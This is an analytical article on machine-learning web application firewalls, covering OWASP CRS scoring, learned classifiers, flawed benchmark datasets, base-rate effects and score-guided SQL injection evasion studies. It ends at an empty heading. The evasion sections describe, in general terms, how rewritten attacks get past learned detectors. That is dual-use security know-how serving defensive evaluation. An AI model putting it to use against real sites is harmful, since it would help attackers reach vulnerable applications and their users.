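# Machine-learning web application firewalls: what laboratory detection rates show about real deployments

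## What a web application firewall is and where machine learning enters

A web application firewall (WAF) is a filter in front of a website or online service. It inspects each incoming request and lets it pass, logs it or blocks it. Organisations use WAFs because they can stop attacks that exploit programming mistakes nobody has found or repaired yet. Dedicated products appeared in the late 1990s, and ModSecurity, the best-known open-source WAF, followed in 2002. In the traditional design, security experts write the patterns that the filter looks for. Many current products add a model trained on data. A learned WAF is one in which such a model decides, or helps decide, whether a request is an attack. In published tests, learned WAFs often detect more than 99% of attacks.

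### One request, and two ways to abuse it

When a customer submits a login form, the browser sends an HTTP request, which is a block of structured text. Its first line contains the address and the method (roughly, whether the browser is fetching or submitting something). The headers after it contain cookies and details about the browser, and a body often follows with what the customer typed. The named values in the request, such as the username and password, are its parameters.

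The request reaches the WAF first. If the WAF finds nothing wrong, it forwards the request to the application, which typically puts some of the parameters into a database query and builds a page from the results. The page returns through the WAF, which may inspect it too. The WAF and the application parse the request separately and occasionally interpret the same text differently, which is called a parsing discrepancy.

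SQL injection exploits the database step. Applications send commands to databases in SQL, and a carelessly written application pastes the visitor's input into a half-finished SQL command. An attacker who types a fragment of SQL in place of a name changes the command, because nothing in it separates the programmer's words from the visitor's. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues, 2023) gives the login form as the standard case, in which a suitable fragment in the username field cancels the password check, so the attacker needs only a valid username to log in.

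Cross-site scripting (XSS) targets a site's visitors. The attacker gets the site to include a script in a page, for instance through a comment field, and the next visitor's browser runs the script as if the site had supplied it.

Both attacks are hard to filter because they consist of ordinary characters in an ordinary field. Some surnames contain apostrophes, and visitors to a programming forum often post SQL for legitimate reasons. A filter has to classify input from the text alone, usually with no information about what the application will do with it.

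### How the Core Rule Set scores a request

Most research on learned WAFs uses the Core Rule Set (CRS) as a starting point or a baseline for comparison. These hand-written rules come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a foundation. The project's *CRS Documentation* describes them as a free and open-source collection of generic attack-detection rules for ModSecurity and compatible WAFs. Floris and colleagues list Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare among the commercial services that use them. *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024) counts 319 rules in version 4.0.0, 60 of which target SQL injection.

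A detection rule that matches a request adds points to the request's total rather than blocking it directly. The number of points depends on the rule's assigned severity: 5 for critical, 4 for error, 3 for warning, and 2 for notice. Once all the request rules have run, the WAF compares the total with a threshold. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, the default threshold for requests is 5, and the WAF blocks any request whose total meets or exceeds the threshold.

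If a request triggers one warning rule (3 points) and one notice rule (2 points), it scores 5 and the WAF blocks it. With the notice rule alone, it would score 2 and pass. A single critical rule adds 5 points, which is enough to block a request by itself.

The same 7 points would not block a request under Cloudflare's version of the rules, for which the company's *Concepts* page lists thresholds of 25, 40 (the default) and 60. At the usual five points for a critical match, eight rules have to match before the total reaches 40. OWASP CRS criticizes Cloudflare by name, saying that its higher default is not a proper implementation and will let attacks through. One possible reason a vendor may prefer a higher threshold is that, according to Cloudflare's page, file uploads may trigger a block at 25, the most sensitive of its settings.

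The objection is well founded because the rules cover different attacks unevenly. More than 50 rules deal with SQL injection, so a real attempt easily collects 15 or 20 points. A rare protocol attack may be covered by a single rule, so it can never score more than 5. If the threshold is raised to 10, the WAF still stops much of the SQL injection but misses every instance of the rarer attack. A test made up of SQL injection would show little of this drop in detection.

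A second setting, the paranoia level, decides which rules run. The levels go from 1 to 4, and each includes the rules of those below it. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1 for every web server because its rules rarely raise false alarms. Level 2 suits sites that handle real user data, such as online shops, and level 3 suits online banking. Level 4 catches almost every possible attack but also flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and an operator may need weeks to write the exceptions that make the site usable again. The figures in Scano and colleagues imply that 20 SQL injection rules are active at level 1, 51 at level 2, 58 at level 3 and all 60 at level 4.

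Even the rules included in "CRS at level 1" change between versions. Version 4 moved a significant number of rules to higher levels, and OWASP CRS (2026) warns in its migration guide that a site which stays on level 1 may no longer detect some attacks that it used to detect. A fresh installation also contains no information about the application behind it, as OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* points out, so operators add exceptions that switch off particular rules for particular pages or fields until the false alarms stop. Two companies with the same version, level and threshold can therefore end up with noticeably different filters.

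### Where a trained model fits in

The smallest change keeps the hand-written rules and lets a model set the points. Scano and colleagues did this in ModSec-Learn. They turned each request into a list of ones and zeros, one entry per SQL injection rule, with a one where the rule had fired. Then they trained standard classifiers on requests with known labels. In the linear versions the result has the same form as the CRS sum,

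$$\text{score}(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

where $x_j$ records whether rule $j$ fired, $w_j$ is the learned weight that replaces the expert's 2, 3, 4 or 5, and $b$ is a constant. A learned weight can be zero, and one version of the model dropped 18 rules in this way without losing accuracy. It can also be negative, if a rule fires more often on legitimate requests than on attacks. The limit of the design is that the model never sees the request itself. Two requests that set off the same rules are identical to it.

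A classifier that works on the text of the request does not have that limit. *WADBERT* (Luo, Zhao and co-authors, 2026) splits each request into its address and its parameters and passes the two parts through separate neural language models. It averages the outputs for the parameters and combines the result with the output for the address to get a probability that the request is malicious. Swapping the order of two parameters usually changes nothing for the application, but when the researchers reversed the order in their test requests, six other classifiers lost between 2.5 and 11.4 points on a standard accuracy measure (the F1 score, discussed below), while WADBERT lost none because an average does not depend on order. A text classifier can therefore learn patterns that have nothing to do with whether a request is an attack, and a test can reveal such a pattern only if someone has thought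 to check for it.

Both of these designs learn from examples of attacks. The alternative is to learn what normal requests to one particular application look like and to flag departures from that. Such a policy has to define, for each address in the application, which fields it accepts and with what types, ranges and characters, as *WAPP* (2026) puts it. FortiWeb, a commercial WAF from the security company Fortinet, is a working example, and Fortinet's *ML Based Anomaly Detection* explains it in some detail. The product collects parameter values from live traffic and reduces each to a pattern, with any run of letters becoming one symbol and any run of digits another, so that two quite different e-mail addresses yield the same pattern. After 400 samples it builds a first statistical model. At 1,200 it checks whether new patterns are still arriving in quantity, and it moves to its standard model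 only when they have levelled off. It then treats a value as anomalous if

$$p > \mu + k\sigma,$$

where $p$ is the product's anomaly measure for the value, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the collected samples, and $k$ is a "strictness level" from 1 to 10 that the operator picks. (Despite the name, a smaller $k$ makes the filter stricter.)

An unusual value often comes from a new feature of the site, so FortiWeb passes anomalies to a second set of models, which Fortinet has trained in advance on samples of seven attack types. FortiWeb treats a request as an attack only if it is unusual for the site and also resembles a known kind of attack. Fortinet's *Viewing parameters with abnormal values* describes a button in a later version that lets operators mark a flagged request as harmless and rebuilds the model to accept similar ones. The open-source WAF open-appsec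 also combines two kinds of learning. Its *Using the Advanced Machine Learning Model* describes one model that the developers trained offline on millions of labelled requests and another that learns on the protected site from its own traffic.

Finally, large vendors compute attack scores with their own unpublished models. Cloudflare's *WAF attack score* describes a score for each request from 1 (almost certainly malicious) to 99 (likely clean). Customers decide how to use the score, but the company suggests that they begin by blocking requests that score 20 or less. It advises against blocking everything below 50 on the score alone, because the range from 21 to 50 can include legitimate requests. The score is meant to catch variations on known attacks that the hand-written rules miss, but its training data came largely from those same rules. In an earlier post, Cloudflare engineers describe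 gathering millions of attack samples that the company's rule-based WAF had correctly caught.

F5, another large vendor, places its model at a different point. In F5's *AI Powered Risk Scoring*, a neural network classifies a request as malicious or benign only after at least one hand-written signature has fired, so an attack that sets off no signature never reaches the model. F5 also claims better detection of previously unseen attacks. With this design, any such gain presumably has to come from the signatures. For example, customers could switch on less accurate signatures because the neural network weeds out their false alarms. The phrase "uses machine learning" on a data sheet can refer to either vendor's design, although the two fail in different ways.

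### What the measures mean

Two rates describe a WAF's performance in a test. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attack requests that it flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Both are needed to judge a WAF, since one that flags every request has a detection rate of 100%.

Nearly every WAF described above has a threshold, and moving it raises or lowers the detection rate and the false alarm rate together. A threshold and the two rates it produces are called an operating point. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It shows all the trade-offs that one model offers on one collection of requests, and an operator has to choose one point on it.

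Scano and colleagues drew these curves for the CRS and their learned versions, using 5,000 SQL injection samples and 5,000 legitimate ones. They then read off the detection rate where 1% of the legitimate samples raised an alarm. The learned version in this table is a logistic regression, one of the linear models.

| Paranoia level | CRS with its standard points | CRS rules with learned weights |
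|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 3 | 68.55% | 99.35% |
| 4 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

In the middle column, adding rules lowers detection because the false-alarm rate is fixed at 1%. Extra rules also fire on legitimate requests, so the threshold has to rise to hold that rate, and attacks with modest total scores then fall below it. At the recommended threshold of 5, level 4 would instead catch at least as many attacks as level 1 and raise at least as many false alarms. The table fairly compares two ways of weighting rules, but it doesn't show an operator how the CRS performs as installed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a shop with a million legitimate requests a day would turn away 10,000 of them.

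In the first row, the learned weights bring no improvement, most likely because some attacks trigger none of the 20 rules on level 1. No choice of weights can separate those attacks from harmless requests that also trigger none.

Many papers report an F1 score instead of these two rates. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate (which these papers call recall) and precision, the share of flagged requests that really are attacks. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. Luo and Zhao report an F1 of 99.59% on a public data set in which 68% of the requests are attacks. Their precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 0.36%. If the same detection and false alarm rates held on a site where one request in a thousand is an attack, then out of a million requests the WAF would flag some 994 of the 1,000 attacks along with about 3,600 legitimate requests. The F1 score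 would drop to around 35%, even though the classifier was just as good as before. The detection rate and the false alarm rate together therefore carry over to a new site better than F1 does, but only if the new site's requests resemble those in the test.

### What an attacker may know

Attackers make that resemblance doubtful from the start, because they can observe the WAF's response and try again. How well this works depends on what they can see.

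An attacker who has the model can test many variants on a private machine and send the target only one that passes. Attackers facing the plain CRS are usually close to this position, because anyone can download the rules and their default points, and the unknowns are the site's version, level, threshold and exceptions. An attacker without the model may still have score feedback, a number for each attempt that shows whether the last change helped even when the WAF blocked the request. The attack program that Floris and colleagues used relies on this feedback, keeping changes that lower the WAF's confidence and discarding the others. With decision-only feedback, the attacker learns only whether each request got through and can't tell which blocked attempt came closest.

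Visitors to a real site usually see only whether a request was blocked or passed. Vendors do show scores to their customers, however, and an attacker can become a customer. Still, an experiment that gives the attacker a score, or the whole model, tests a different situation from one that reveals only the outcome. The number of attempts it allows also matters.

A published detection rate measures how one WAF performed at one setting on one collection of requests, usually assembled before the test began. A company choosing a WAF will run it at another setting, in front of another application, against attackers who change their next request when the last one fails. How well the published rate predicts performance under those conditions is an empirical question, and different kinds of test address different parts of it.

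## Detection rates on fixed test sets

Most published detection rates above 99% come from experiments in which researchers label each request in a collection as an attack or as legitimate, then split the collection at random. They train a model on the larger part and score it on the smaller one, which is a fixed test set because nobody changes it in response to the WAF.

The test of WADBERT, the neural classifier described earlier, is typical. Luo and Zhao removed duplicate requests from two public data sets, CSIC 2010 and SR-BH 2020, then trained the model on a random 70% of each and tested it on the rest. The model classified 99.71% of the test requests correctly on CSIC 2010 and 99.44% on SR-BH 2020. Its precision and recall on CSIC 2010 imply about eight false alarms among roughly 10,800 legitimate requests.

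*Enhanced Web Payload Classification Using WAMM* (2025) reports 99.59% accuracy for an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees to sort requests into attack categories. Its data also started out as SR-BH 2020. According to *Augmenting SR-BH 2020*, a blog post by the security company Cyshield, language models corrected the labels, and the team added newly generated legitimate traffic and new attacks made with a testing tool. Where the language model got a label wrong, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

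Results were less favorable in a much smaller test. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the CRS at level 1 with its default threshold on 117 exploitable attacks and 75 legitimate requests, and asked four large language models whether each request was an exploitable attack. The language models detected between 94.9% and 98.3% of the attacks but flagged between 28% and 40% of the legitimate requests. The CRS detected 113 attacks (96.6%) and flagged 15 legitimate requests (20%).

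The 20% probably reflects which 75 requests the researchers chose more than ordinary traffic, because no shop could run a filter that blocks a fifth of its customers' requests, and level 1 is supposed to be the CRS setting with the fewest false alarms. The samples are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the CRS's detection rate runs from 91.5% to 98.7%, which covers the results of all four language models.

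### How the public data sets were made

Three researchers at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) built the CSIC 2010 test set around their own Spanish-language online shop. They collected real names, addresses and other values and sorted them into two databases, one "normal" and one "anomalous". A program then generated requests for every page of the shop, filling normal requests with random values from the first database and anomalous requests with values from the second. Two security-testing tools helped produce the attacks. The test set contains 36,000 normal requests and more than 25,000 anomalous ones.

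The "anomalous" category in CSIC 2010 is wider than "attack" because it includes harmless mistakes, such as a telephone number made of letters. A WAF that lets such a mistake through scores lower on the test, although allowing it may be correct on a real site.

The makers also intended WAFs to be trained on normal traffic alone, with anomalous requests appearing only in the test, so they published a training part without any attacks. A random split of the whole collection, like the one Luo and Zhao used, puts anomalous requests into the training data. The classifier then trains on attacks produced from the same database and with the same tools as those in the test, which is a far easier task than the one the makers intended.

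*Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic* (2020) criticises CSIC 2010 for containing very few types of attack and only traffic from one computer to one site. But it also supports using the dataset, because the labels are accurate and anyone can download the data, which is unusual in network security.

SQL injection researchers often use a second collection. For *WAF-A-MoLE*, Demetrio and Costa (2020) needed legitimate SQL queries and knew of no public set, so they generated their own from a small grammar. The grammar produces four kinds of database command (read, change, delete and insert) and fills in values from lists of countries, English first names and the like. For the attacks, they took values from sqlmap and OWASP ZAP, two common security-testing tools. According to Floris and colleagues, the set contains 393,629 malicious and 345,199 benign queries.

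The benign half of this set consists of complete database commands, which website visitors hardly ever send. A visitor types a name, and the application writes the command around it. Demetrio and Costa were imitating what the database receives, but a WAF inspects what the visitor sent, before the application builds the command. Every "legitimate" sample is therefore full of the SQL keywords that rules against SQL injection match.

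The ModSec-Learn set is closer to a WAF's real input. Its 25,000 benign requests come from a collection that open-appsec assembled from real websites for its product comparison. The 25,000 attacks come from several sources, including sqlmap running with scripts that disguise its output.

A more recent approach gives the whole job to software agents. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Honeypot-Based Request-Response Context Dataset for Improved SQL Injection Detection Performance*, had one agent write malicious and benign requests while another handled the database's responses, and stored 140,973 labelled pairs of request and response. Two standard kinds of neural network gained more than 40% in accuracy on some tasks when they were given the response too. Whether that means percentage points or a relative gain, the versions without the response must have been below 72%. In Luo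 and Zhao's tests, a network that combines the same two kinds reached 96.72% on CSIC 2010 from the request alone. The tasks are not identical, but a gap that wide suggests that CSIC 2010 is an easy test. (The response is of limited use to a WAF in any case. By the time the WAF sees it, the application has already executed the request.)

The label "attack" can be doubtful. Sun and colleagues submitted their 200 attack samples to deliberately vulnerable practice applications. They confirmed the effect or mechanism of 174, found that nine did not work, and could not settle the other 17. In the detection test, they separated out 57 requests that looked like attacks but were not exploitable, and the CRS flagged 45 of these. Counting all 57 as attacks would lower the CRS's detection rate from 96.6% to 90.8%, while counting them as legitimate would raise its false alarm rate from 20% to 45%. An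 operator would usually be happy to block a failed attack, so counting them as attacks seems closer to what a WAF is for, but researchers need to tell readers which count they chose.

### What a model can learn besides maliciousness

In all of these collections, the attacks and the legitimate requests come from different sources. A model that separates them well may have learned to recognise attacks, or it may have learned to recognise the source of a request. The test score is the same in both cases, because the test set comes from the same sources as the training set.

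A model can score well on the WAF-A-MoLE set, for example, just by telling the output of one query generator from that of two testing tools. It could do so using typical lengths, spacing, frequently used numbers or the narrow list of names, none of which is related to harm. A model that relied on such traits could miss an attack written by hand and flag a harmless request from a customer whose name is not on the list.

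A well-documented case comes from the neighbouring field of network intrusion detection, where models look at traffic statistics instead of the text of requests. University of Sannio's *Behind the scenes* explains why a research group had to replace its own data set. Missing commas in one of the group's attack programs had joined several browser names into one very long string. This made the program's packets unusually long, so a single measurement of packet length was enough to identify the attacks. The researchers concluded that machine learning had been overkill for this part of their data. They found the bug only after a long investigation, which began when explanation tools showed what the models were relying on.

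*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites a similar finding about a widely used benchmark. Classifiers could reach high accuracy on it using only the destination port, the number that identifies which service the traffic is addressed to. In that data set, certain attacks always went to certain ports.

This problem also affects web requests. Luo and Zhao tested a cut-down WADBERT that received only the method and address of each request, without the parameters. On SR-BH 2020, it still classified 94.83% of requests correctly. The researchers attribute this to the many attacks in the data set that sit in the address itself. That is reasonable, but a model could get the same result by memorising which addresses the attackers happened to visit. On CSIC 2010, the cut-down model detected 98.54% of the attacks, but its precision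 implies that it also flagged about 44% of the legitimate requests, so the address clearly carries too little information in that data set.

A model's design limits which shortcuts it can learn. The ModSec-Learn classifiers take as input only which CRS rules fired, so they cannot use spacing or an odd browser name unless some rule reacts to it. They can still learn which rules sqlmap tends to trigger. A classifier that takes the full text as input can learn from many more irrelevant clues, and its designers have to rule these out one at a time, as Luo and Zhao did with the order of parameters.

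### The same rules on two data sets

Floris and colleagues show most clearly how much a detection rate depends on the data. They ran the same version of the CRS, with only its SQL injection rules, on the WAF-A-MoLE and ModSec-Learn sets and measured the detection rate on each at a 1% false alarm rate. They also trained models on each set separately. The last row of the table shows one of these models, again a logistic regression.

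| At 1% false alarms | WAF-A-MoLE set | ModSec-Learn set |
|---|---|---|
| CRS, level 1 | 63.85% | 92.80% |
| CRS, level 2 | 66.82% | 85.22% |
| CRS, level 4 | 61.00% | 75.71% |
| Level 4 rules, learned weights | 86.60% | 99.46% |

At level 1, the rules that most sites run detect 29 percentage points more attacks on one test set than on the other. The most likely cause is the benign half of the WAF-A-MoLE set, where legitimate samples that are complete SQL commands set off rules against SQL injection. Holding false alarms at 1% then requires a higher threshold, which misses more attacks.

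The best default setting also differs between the two sets. It is level 2 on the WAF-A-MoLE set and, by a clear margin, level 1 on the ModSec-Learn set. Learned weights beat the best default by about 20 points on the first set and about 7 on the second. The model with learned weights does much worse on the WAF-A-MoLE set, even though the researchers trained it on that data. Detection exceeded 99% on only one of the two sets.

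Detection rates can change even with a new sample from the same set. In the ModSec-Learn paper discussed earlier, Scano and colleagues reported 75.45% for the CRS at level 2. Floris and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, report 85.22% at the same false alarm rate and with data from the same source. The later test used 2,000 attacks and the earlier one 5,000. Sampling alone would not usually shift a rate by ten points, but CRS totals are sums of a few small whole numbers, so large groups of requests share the same total. With 5,000 legitimate requests, a 1% false alarm rate is only 50 requests. A few more or fewer high-scoring legitimate requests in the sample can therefore move the threshold by a whole step, which can change whether hundreds of attacks are detected.

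Demetrio and Costa also tested the CRS on their own queries, and their result shows why a detection rate should be reported with its false alarm rate. They describe a benchmark of 8,000 legitimate and 8,000 malicious queries, and for the CRS at its lowest settings they report an accuracy of 86.10%, a recall of 86.10% and a precision of 100%. On a balanced set, that recall and precision would give an accuracy of about 93%. With no false alarms, accuracy and recall could both be 86.10% only if the test contained attacks alone, in which case precision is automatically 100% and does not measure false alarms. The 86.10% is far higher than the 63.85% that Floris and colleagues measured with data from the same collection, but it most likely has no measured false alarm rate to go with it.

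### Errors in the design of experiments

Security researchers have known about these problems for years. *WAPP* summarizes three works that many in the field use as guides. Arp and colleagues warn against unrealistic set-ups and data leakage, in which information about the test reaches the model during training. TESSERACT, a study of how to evaluate security classifiers over time, argues that tests should keep events in chronological order. Sommer and Paxson ask researchers to compare learned systems with simpler alternatives and to consider how each kind of error affects an operator.

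Leakage is hard to avoid with web requests because so many of them are nearly identical. Deleting exact copies helps. The original SR-BH 2020 contains 907,816 requests according to Cyshield, and Luo and Zhao had 507,276 left after preprocessing and removing duplicates, about 44% fewer. Removing exact copies does not solve the problem on CSIC 2010, because a program generated its requests by filling the same forms with random values. Two registrations that differ only in the customer's name count as different requests, so a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

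Demetrio and Costa's data contain many such repeats. Some of their classifiers reduce each query to a count of its symbols (keywords, operators, values and so on). This step reduced 20,000 legitimate queries to 768 distinct samples and 20,000 malicious queries to 7,963. On average, each distinct legitimate sample represented 26 queries that looked identical to the model. The researchers noticed this and adjusted the training for the imbalance. If someone split the original 40,000 queries at random and kept the repeats, they would be testing mostly on patterns the model had already seen, and the score would measure how well it remembered them.

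How much this inflates web-attack scores is not well known. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) examines a related task, finding passwords and keys left in source code. It reports that duplicates were common in a standard benchmark and distorted the scores of every model tested, from decision trees to modern neural networks. The effect was larger for some families of model than for others, so duplicates can also change which model appears best.

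A random split ignores the order of requests, so a model can be trained on requests from the end of a collection period and tested on requests from the beginning. A deployed WAF cannot be trained on future traffic. It has to handle attacks on vulnerabilities that nobody knew about when its model was trained, and it protects an application whose developers keep adding pages and fields. CSIC 2010 cannot be used to test a model over time because a program generated its requests. Such a test requires dated logs from a real site.

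The choice of comparison also affects whether a detection rate looks like progress. Luo and Zhao compared WADBERT with six other neural networks but not with the CRS. On their version of SR-BH 2020, where 68% of requests are attacks, flagging every request would give an F1 score of 81%. Sun and colleagues did include the CRS. In their test, a language model detected 98.3% of attacks, but the CRS's hand-written rules detected about as many, raised fewer false alarms on the same requests, and used a tiny fraction of the computation.

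In other comparisons, simpler methods also matched or beat more complex ones. In the WAMM study, the tree-based XGBoost model performed best, while deep neural networks lost accuracy when the added training data were noisy. WAPP compared a language model with a fixed statistical procedure for writing rules from the same traffic, and the two blocked attacks about equally well. Large models may still be useful for WAFs, but an accuracy of 99% is weak evidence for using a complicated model until someone has tried a simple one on the same data.

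### Training on one data set and testing on another

Training a model on one collection of requests and testing it on another is the most direct way to find out whether it has learned about attacks or about a data set. A shortcut that relies on patterns in one tool's output or one shop's pages should fail when both the tool and the shop are different. Researchers rarely run such tests on web requests.

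*Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications* (2018) gives two ROC curves for the same kind of detector on each of its data sets, which include traffic to a university's web server. For one curve, the researchers trained the detector on requests to the application under test, and for the other, on requests to different applications. They describe the first curve as the ideal result. Published experiments with random splits nearly always train on the application under test, but a vendor that ships one ready-made model to thousands of customers has trained it on other applications.

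Further tests of this kind in network intrusion detection found severe losses. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained several models on one public data set and tested them on another. A random forest, which also combines many decision trees, had performed best when the training and test data came from the same set, but its accuracy fell to 38.07% on the other set. Swapping the two sets also led to a sharp drop. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* cites another study in which models for industrial networks lost up to 30 points of F1 in the same kind of test.

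These numbers do not transfer directly to WAFs. The two data sets behind the 38.07% had only seven measurements in common, and part of the drop occurred because the models had less information than in the test on a single set. A text classifier does not have this handicap, because web requests have the same basic format everywhere. SQL also looks much the same on every site, which should help a model that detects attacks by their content. But legitimate requests differ widely between a library catalogue, a bank and a programming forum. When a model moves to a new site, its false alarm rate will probably worsen more than its detection rate, but this is a guess until more researchers run the test. Several of the data sets are public, so the test would not be expensive.

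### Why rare attacks make small error rates large

Attacks make up a far larger share of test sets than of ordinary traffic. They account for 41% of CSIC 2010 in Luo and Zhao's version, 53% of the WAF-A-MoLE set and half of the ModSec-Learn set. A balanced set is sensible for training and for measuring the detection rate, which needs plenty of attacks. But as with the F1 score discussed earlier, the accuracy it suggests does not carry over to a site where attacks are rare.

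Suppose that a site receives 10 million requests a day and that 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are attacks. A WAF with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 9,900 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 9,990,000 legitimate requests, which is 99,900. Of all the requests it flags, only 9% are attacks. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of attacks in the traffic, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

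$$\text{share of flags that are attacks} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With a false alarm rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, the same WAF flags 999 legitimate requests a day, and about 91% of its flags are correct. The formula implies that for about half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of attacks in the traffic. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly matter here, because it would add only 100 correct flags a day.

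The 0.1% is an assumption, and the share differs from site to site. If attacks made up 1% of the traffic, half of the requests flagged by a WAF with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would be attacks. To find the share on a real site, researchers need labelled traffic from that site. Cybersecurity Lab's *Dataset Biblio-US17* (2023) contains labelled requests from six and a half months of web server logs at the University of Seville's library. According to the data's catalogue entry, *Labeled HTTP requests dataset*, the attack files contain only requests that were clearly attacks, so a count of them may understate the share. One library's traffic in 2017 can't represent every site, but researchers didn't stage the attacks, and the files are sorted by day, so a model can be trained on the early months and tested on the later ones.

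Most test sets are too small to show whether a WAF reaches a false alarm rate of 0.01%. Floris and colleagues tested with 5,000 legitimate requests from the ModSec-Learn set, and 0.01% of that is half a request. Even with no false alarms, a test needs about 30,000 independent legitimate requests to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. WADBERT's implied false alarm rate on CSIC 2010 is just under 0.08%. On the imaginary site with 10 million requests a day, it would block about 7,600 legitimate requests daily, and a little over half of the flagged requests would be attacks.

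This calculation can overstate the number of false alarms a tuned WAF would produce, because it treats them as if they were spread evenly over all traffic. They often cluster, because one comment field or one oddly named cookie sets off the same rule repeatedly. An operator who writes a single exception may remove thousands of false alarms a day. The 99,900 false alarms in the example are therefore what an untuned WAF would produce, and an operator cannot learn from a test set drawn from other people's websites how many of them a week of tuning would remove.

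### What a fixed test set can establish

Fixed test sets are still the right tool for several jobs, the simplest of which is checking that an update has not broken anything. A developer who runs the same requests through the old and new versions of a WAF can see which attacks the new version no longer catches. For instance, when version 4 of the CRS moved rules to higher paranoia levels, the operator of a site on level 1 could have run a set of known attacks to see which ones now got through. Whether the attacks are typical of real traffic matters little here, because the developer is comparing two versions, not predicting a rate.

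A fixed set can also show that a WAF covers the known attacks in the set. Many attackers use public tools such as sqlmap, so if a WAF misses the standard output of these tools, anyone can find the gap. Missing a published attack in a test is a strong sign that the WAF would also miss it on a live site with the same settings, while catching it shows only that the WAF covers that form of the attack.

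Controlled comparisons also work well. Luo and Zhao reversed the order of the parameters and changed nothing else, so they could attribute the six other classifiers' loss of accuracy to that change. Their speed measurements are useful too. On a powerful data-centre graphics processor, WADBERT handled about 371 requests per second on CSIC 2010 and 124 on SR-BH 2020. Ten million requests a day average 116 per second, so with requests like those in SR-BH 2020, one such processor would barely keep up with the average load and would fall behind at busy times.

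Finally, the detection rate on a fixed test set is an upper limit on the detection rate against attackers who modify the attacks in it. These attackers can also send the attacks unchanged, so any attack the WAF misses in the fixed test will still get through. A WAF that detects 99% of the set can therefore stop at most 99% of these attacks when attackers can try variations. How far the rate falls below that limit depends on how easily attackers can find a variation that works.

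## Experiments with attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker uses the WAF's response to each attempt to choose the next one. Researchers simulate such attackers with programs that search for a version of a blocked attack that the WAF lets through. Most of this work concerns SQL injection, because the same SQL command can be written in many ways and researchers can use a test database to check whether a rewritten command still works.

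### The search loop

The program starts from a blocked attack and makes a function-preserving change, which alters the attack's form but not its effect on the application. It sends the new version and reads the WAF's response. If the response suggests progress, the program keeps the new version and changes it further. Otherwise it returns to an earlier one. It stops when a version gets past the WAF or when it has used up its query budget, the number of requests it may send.

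For SQL injection, some of these changes affect only the layout, such as letter case, spacing and comments. Others write the same value in a different notation, replace an operator with an equivalent one, or add conditions that do not affect the result. A program can combine these changes in any order and number, so one attack has practically unlimited variants.

A fixed test looks at one version of each attack. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for attack $x$ and $t$ is the threshold at which the WAF blocks, the test checks whether $f(x) \ge t$. The adaptive attacker can succeed whenever

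$$\min_{x' \in V(x)} f(x') < t,$$

where $V(x)$ contains all the variants that the allowed changes can produce. A model can score every attack in a test set far above the threshold and still score some variant of each one below it. The evasion rate is the share of initially blocked attacks for which an attacker finds a working variant that passes, and it always depends on the query budget.

### WAF-A-MoLE and the value of a visible score

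WAF-A-MoLE, the 2020 tool whose training data appeared in the previous section, was an early demonstration of this loop against learned detectors. It relies on the detector's scores, which it uses to rank its variants so that it always modifies the lowest-scoring one next. In each round it makes several new variants, scores them in parallel, and keeps only those that score lower than the version they came from.

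Demetrio and Costa ran the guided search against nine detectors. One was WAF-Brain, a neural network that processes a query a few characters at a time. Four were standard classifiers that use only a count of the query's symbols. The other four were versions of SQLiGoT, which represents a query as a graph showing which symbols stand near each other. The search began with one simple SQL injection that all nine flagged with full confidence. For comparison, the researchers ran 100 searches per detector that applied the same changes at random, and kept the best result. None of the random searches evaded SQLiGoT, but a single guided run did.

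In a companion paper on the tool, Demetrio and Costa give the number of rounds for seven of the detectors. The table lists these numbers alongside the detection rates from the fixed test.

| Detector | Attacks detected in the fixed test | Rounds until the attack passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, symbol counts | 98.33% | 2 |
| Gaussian support vector machine, symbol counts | 97.82% | 3 |
| WAF-Brain | 96.73% | 7 |
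| Linear support vector machine, symbol counts | 98.76% | 24 |
| Naive Bayes, symbol counts | 98.71% | 46 |
| SQLiGoT, undirected proportional | 97.31% | 134 |
| SQLiGoT, undirected unproportional | 97.05% | 290 |

The detection rates lie within about two percentage points of each other, while the number of rounds needed to evade the models varies by a factor of 145. Anyone choosing by detection rate would have preferred the random forest to SQLiGoT, although attackers evaded the random forest after two rounds. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' inputs. The symbol counts of attacks and harmless queries overlap, so a few additions can make an attack resemble a harmless query. SQLiGoT's graph describes each symbol several times, so a single change barely moves the score.

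The result for Naive Bayes is misleading, though. Its accuracy on the balanced test was 50.16%, which means it also flagged about 98% of the legitimate queries. A detector that blocks almost everything is hard to get past, but this one still failed after 46 rounds.

The round counts also understate the attacker's effort. They come from the best of several runs against each detector, and each round contains several variants, so there were more queries than rounds. Every search started from the same attack, so the experiment yields no evasion rate. It does show that some variant of that attack evaded each detector, which is enough to refute the idea that 98% detection implies robustness.

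The researchers also left out WAFs that combine rules with a model, where the difficulty of evasion depends on how the two are combined. If either part can block a request, the attacker needs a variant that passes both. In a design like FortiWeb's, which blocks a request only when two checks both flag it, getting past one is enough.

### When the attacker sees only the decision

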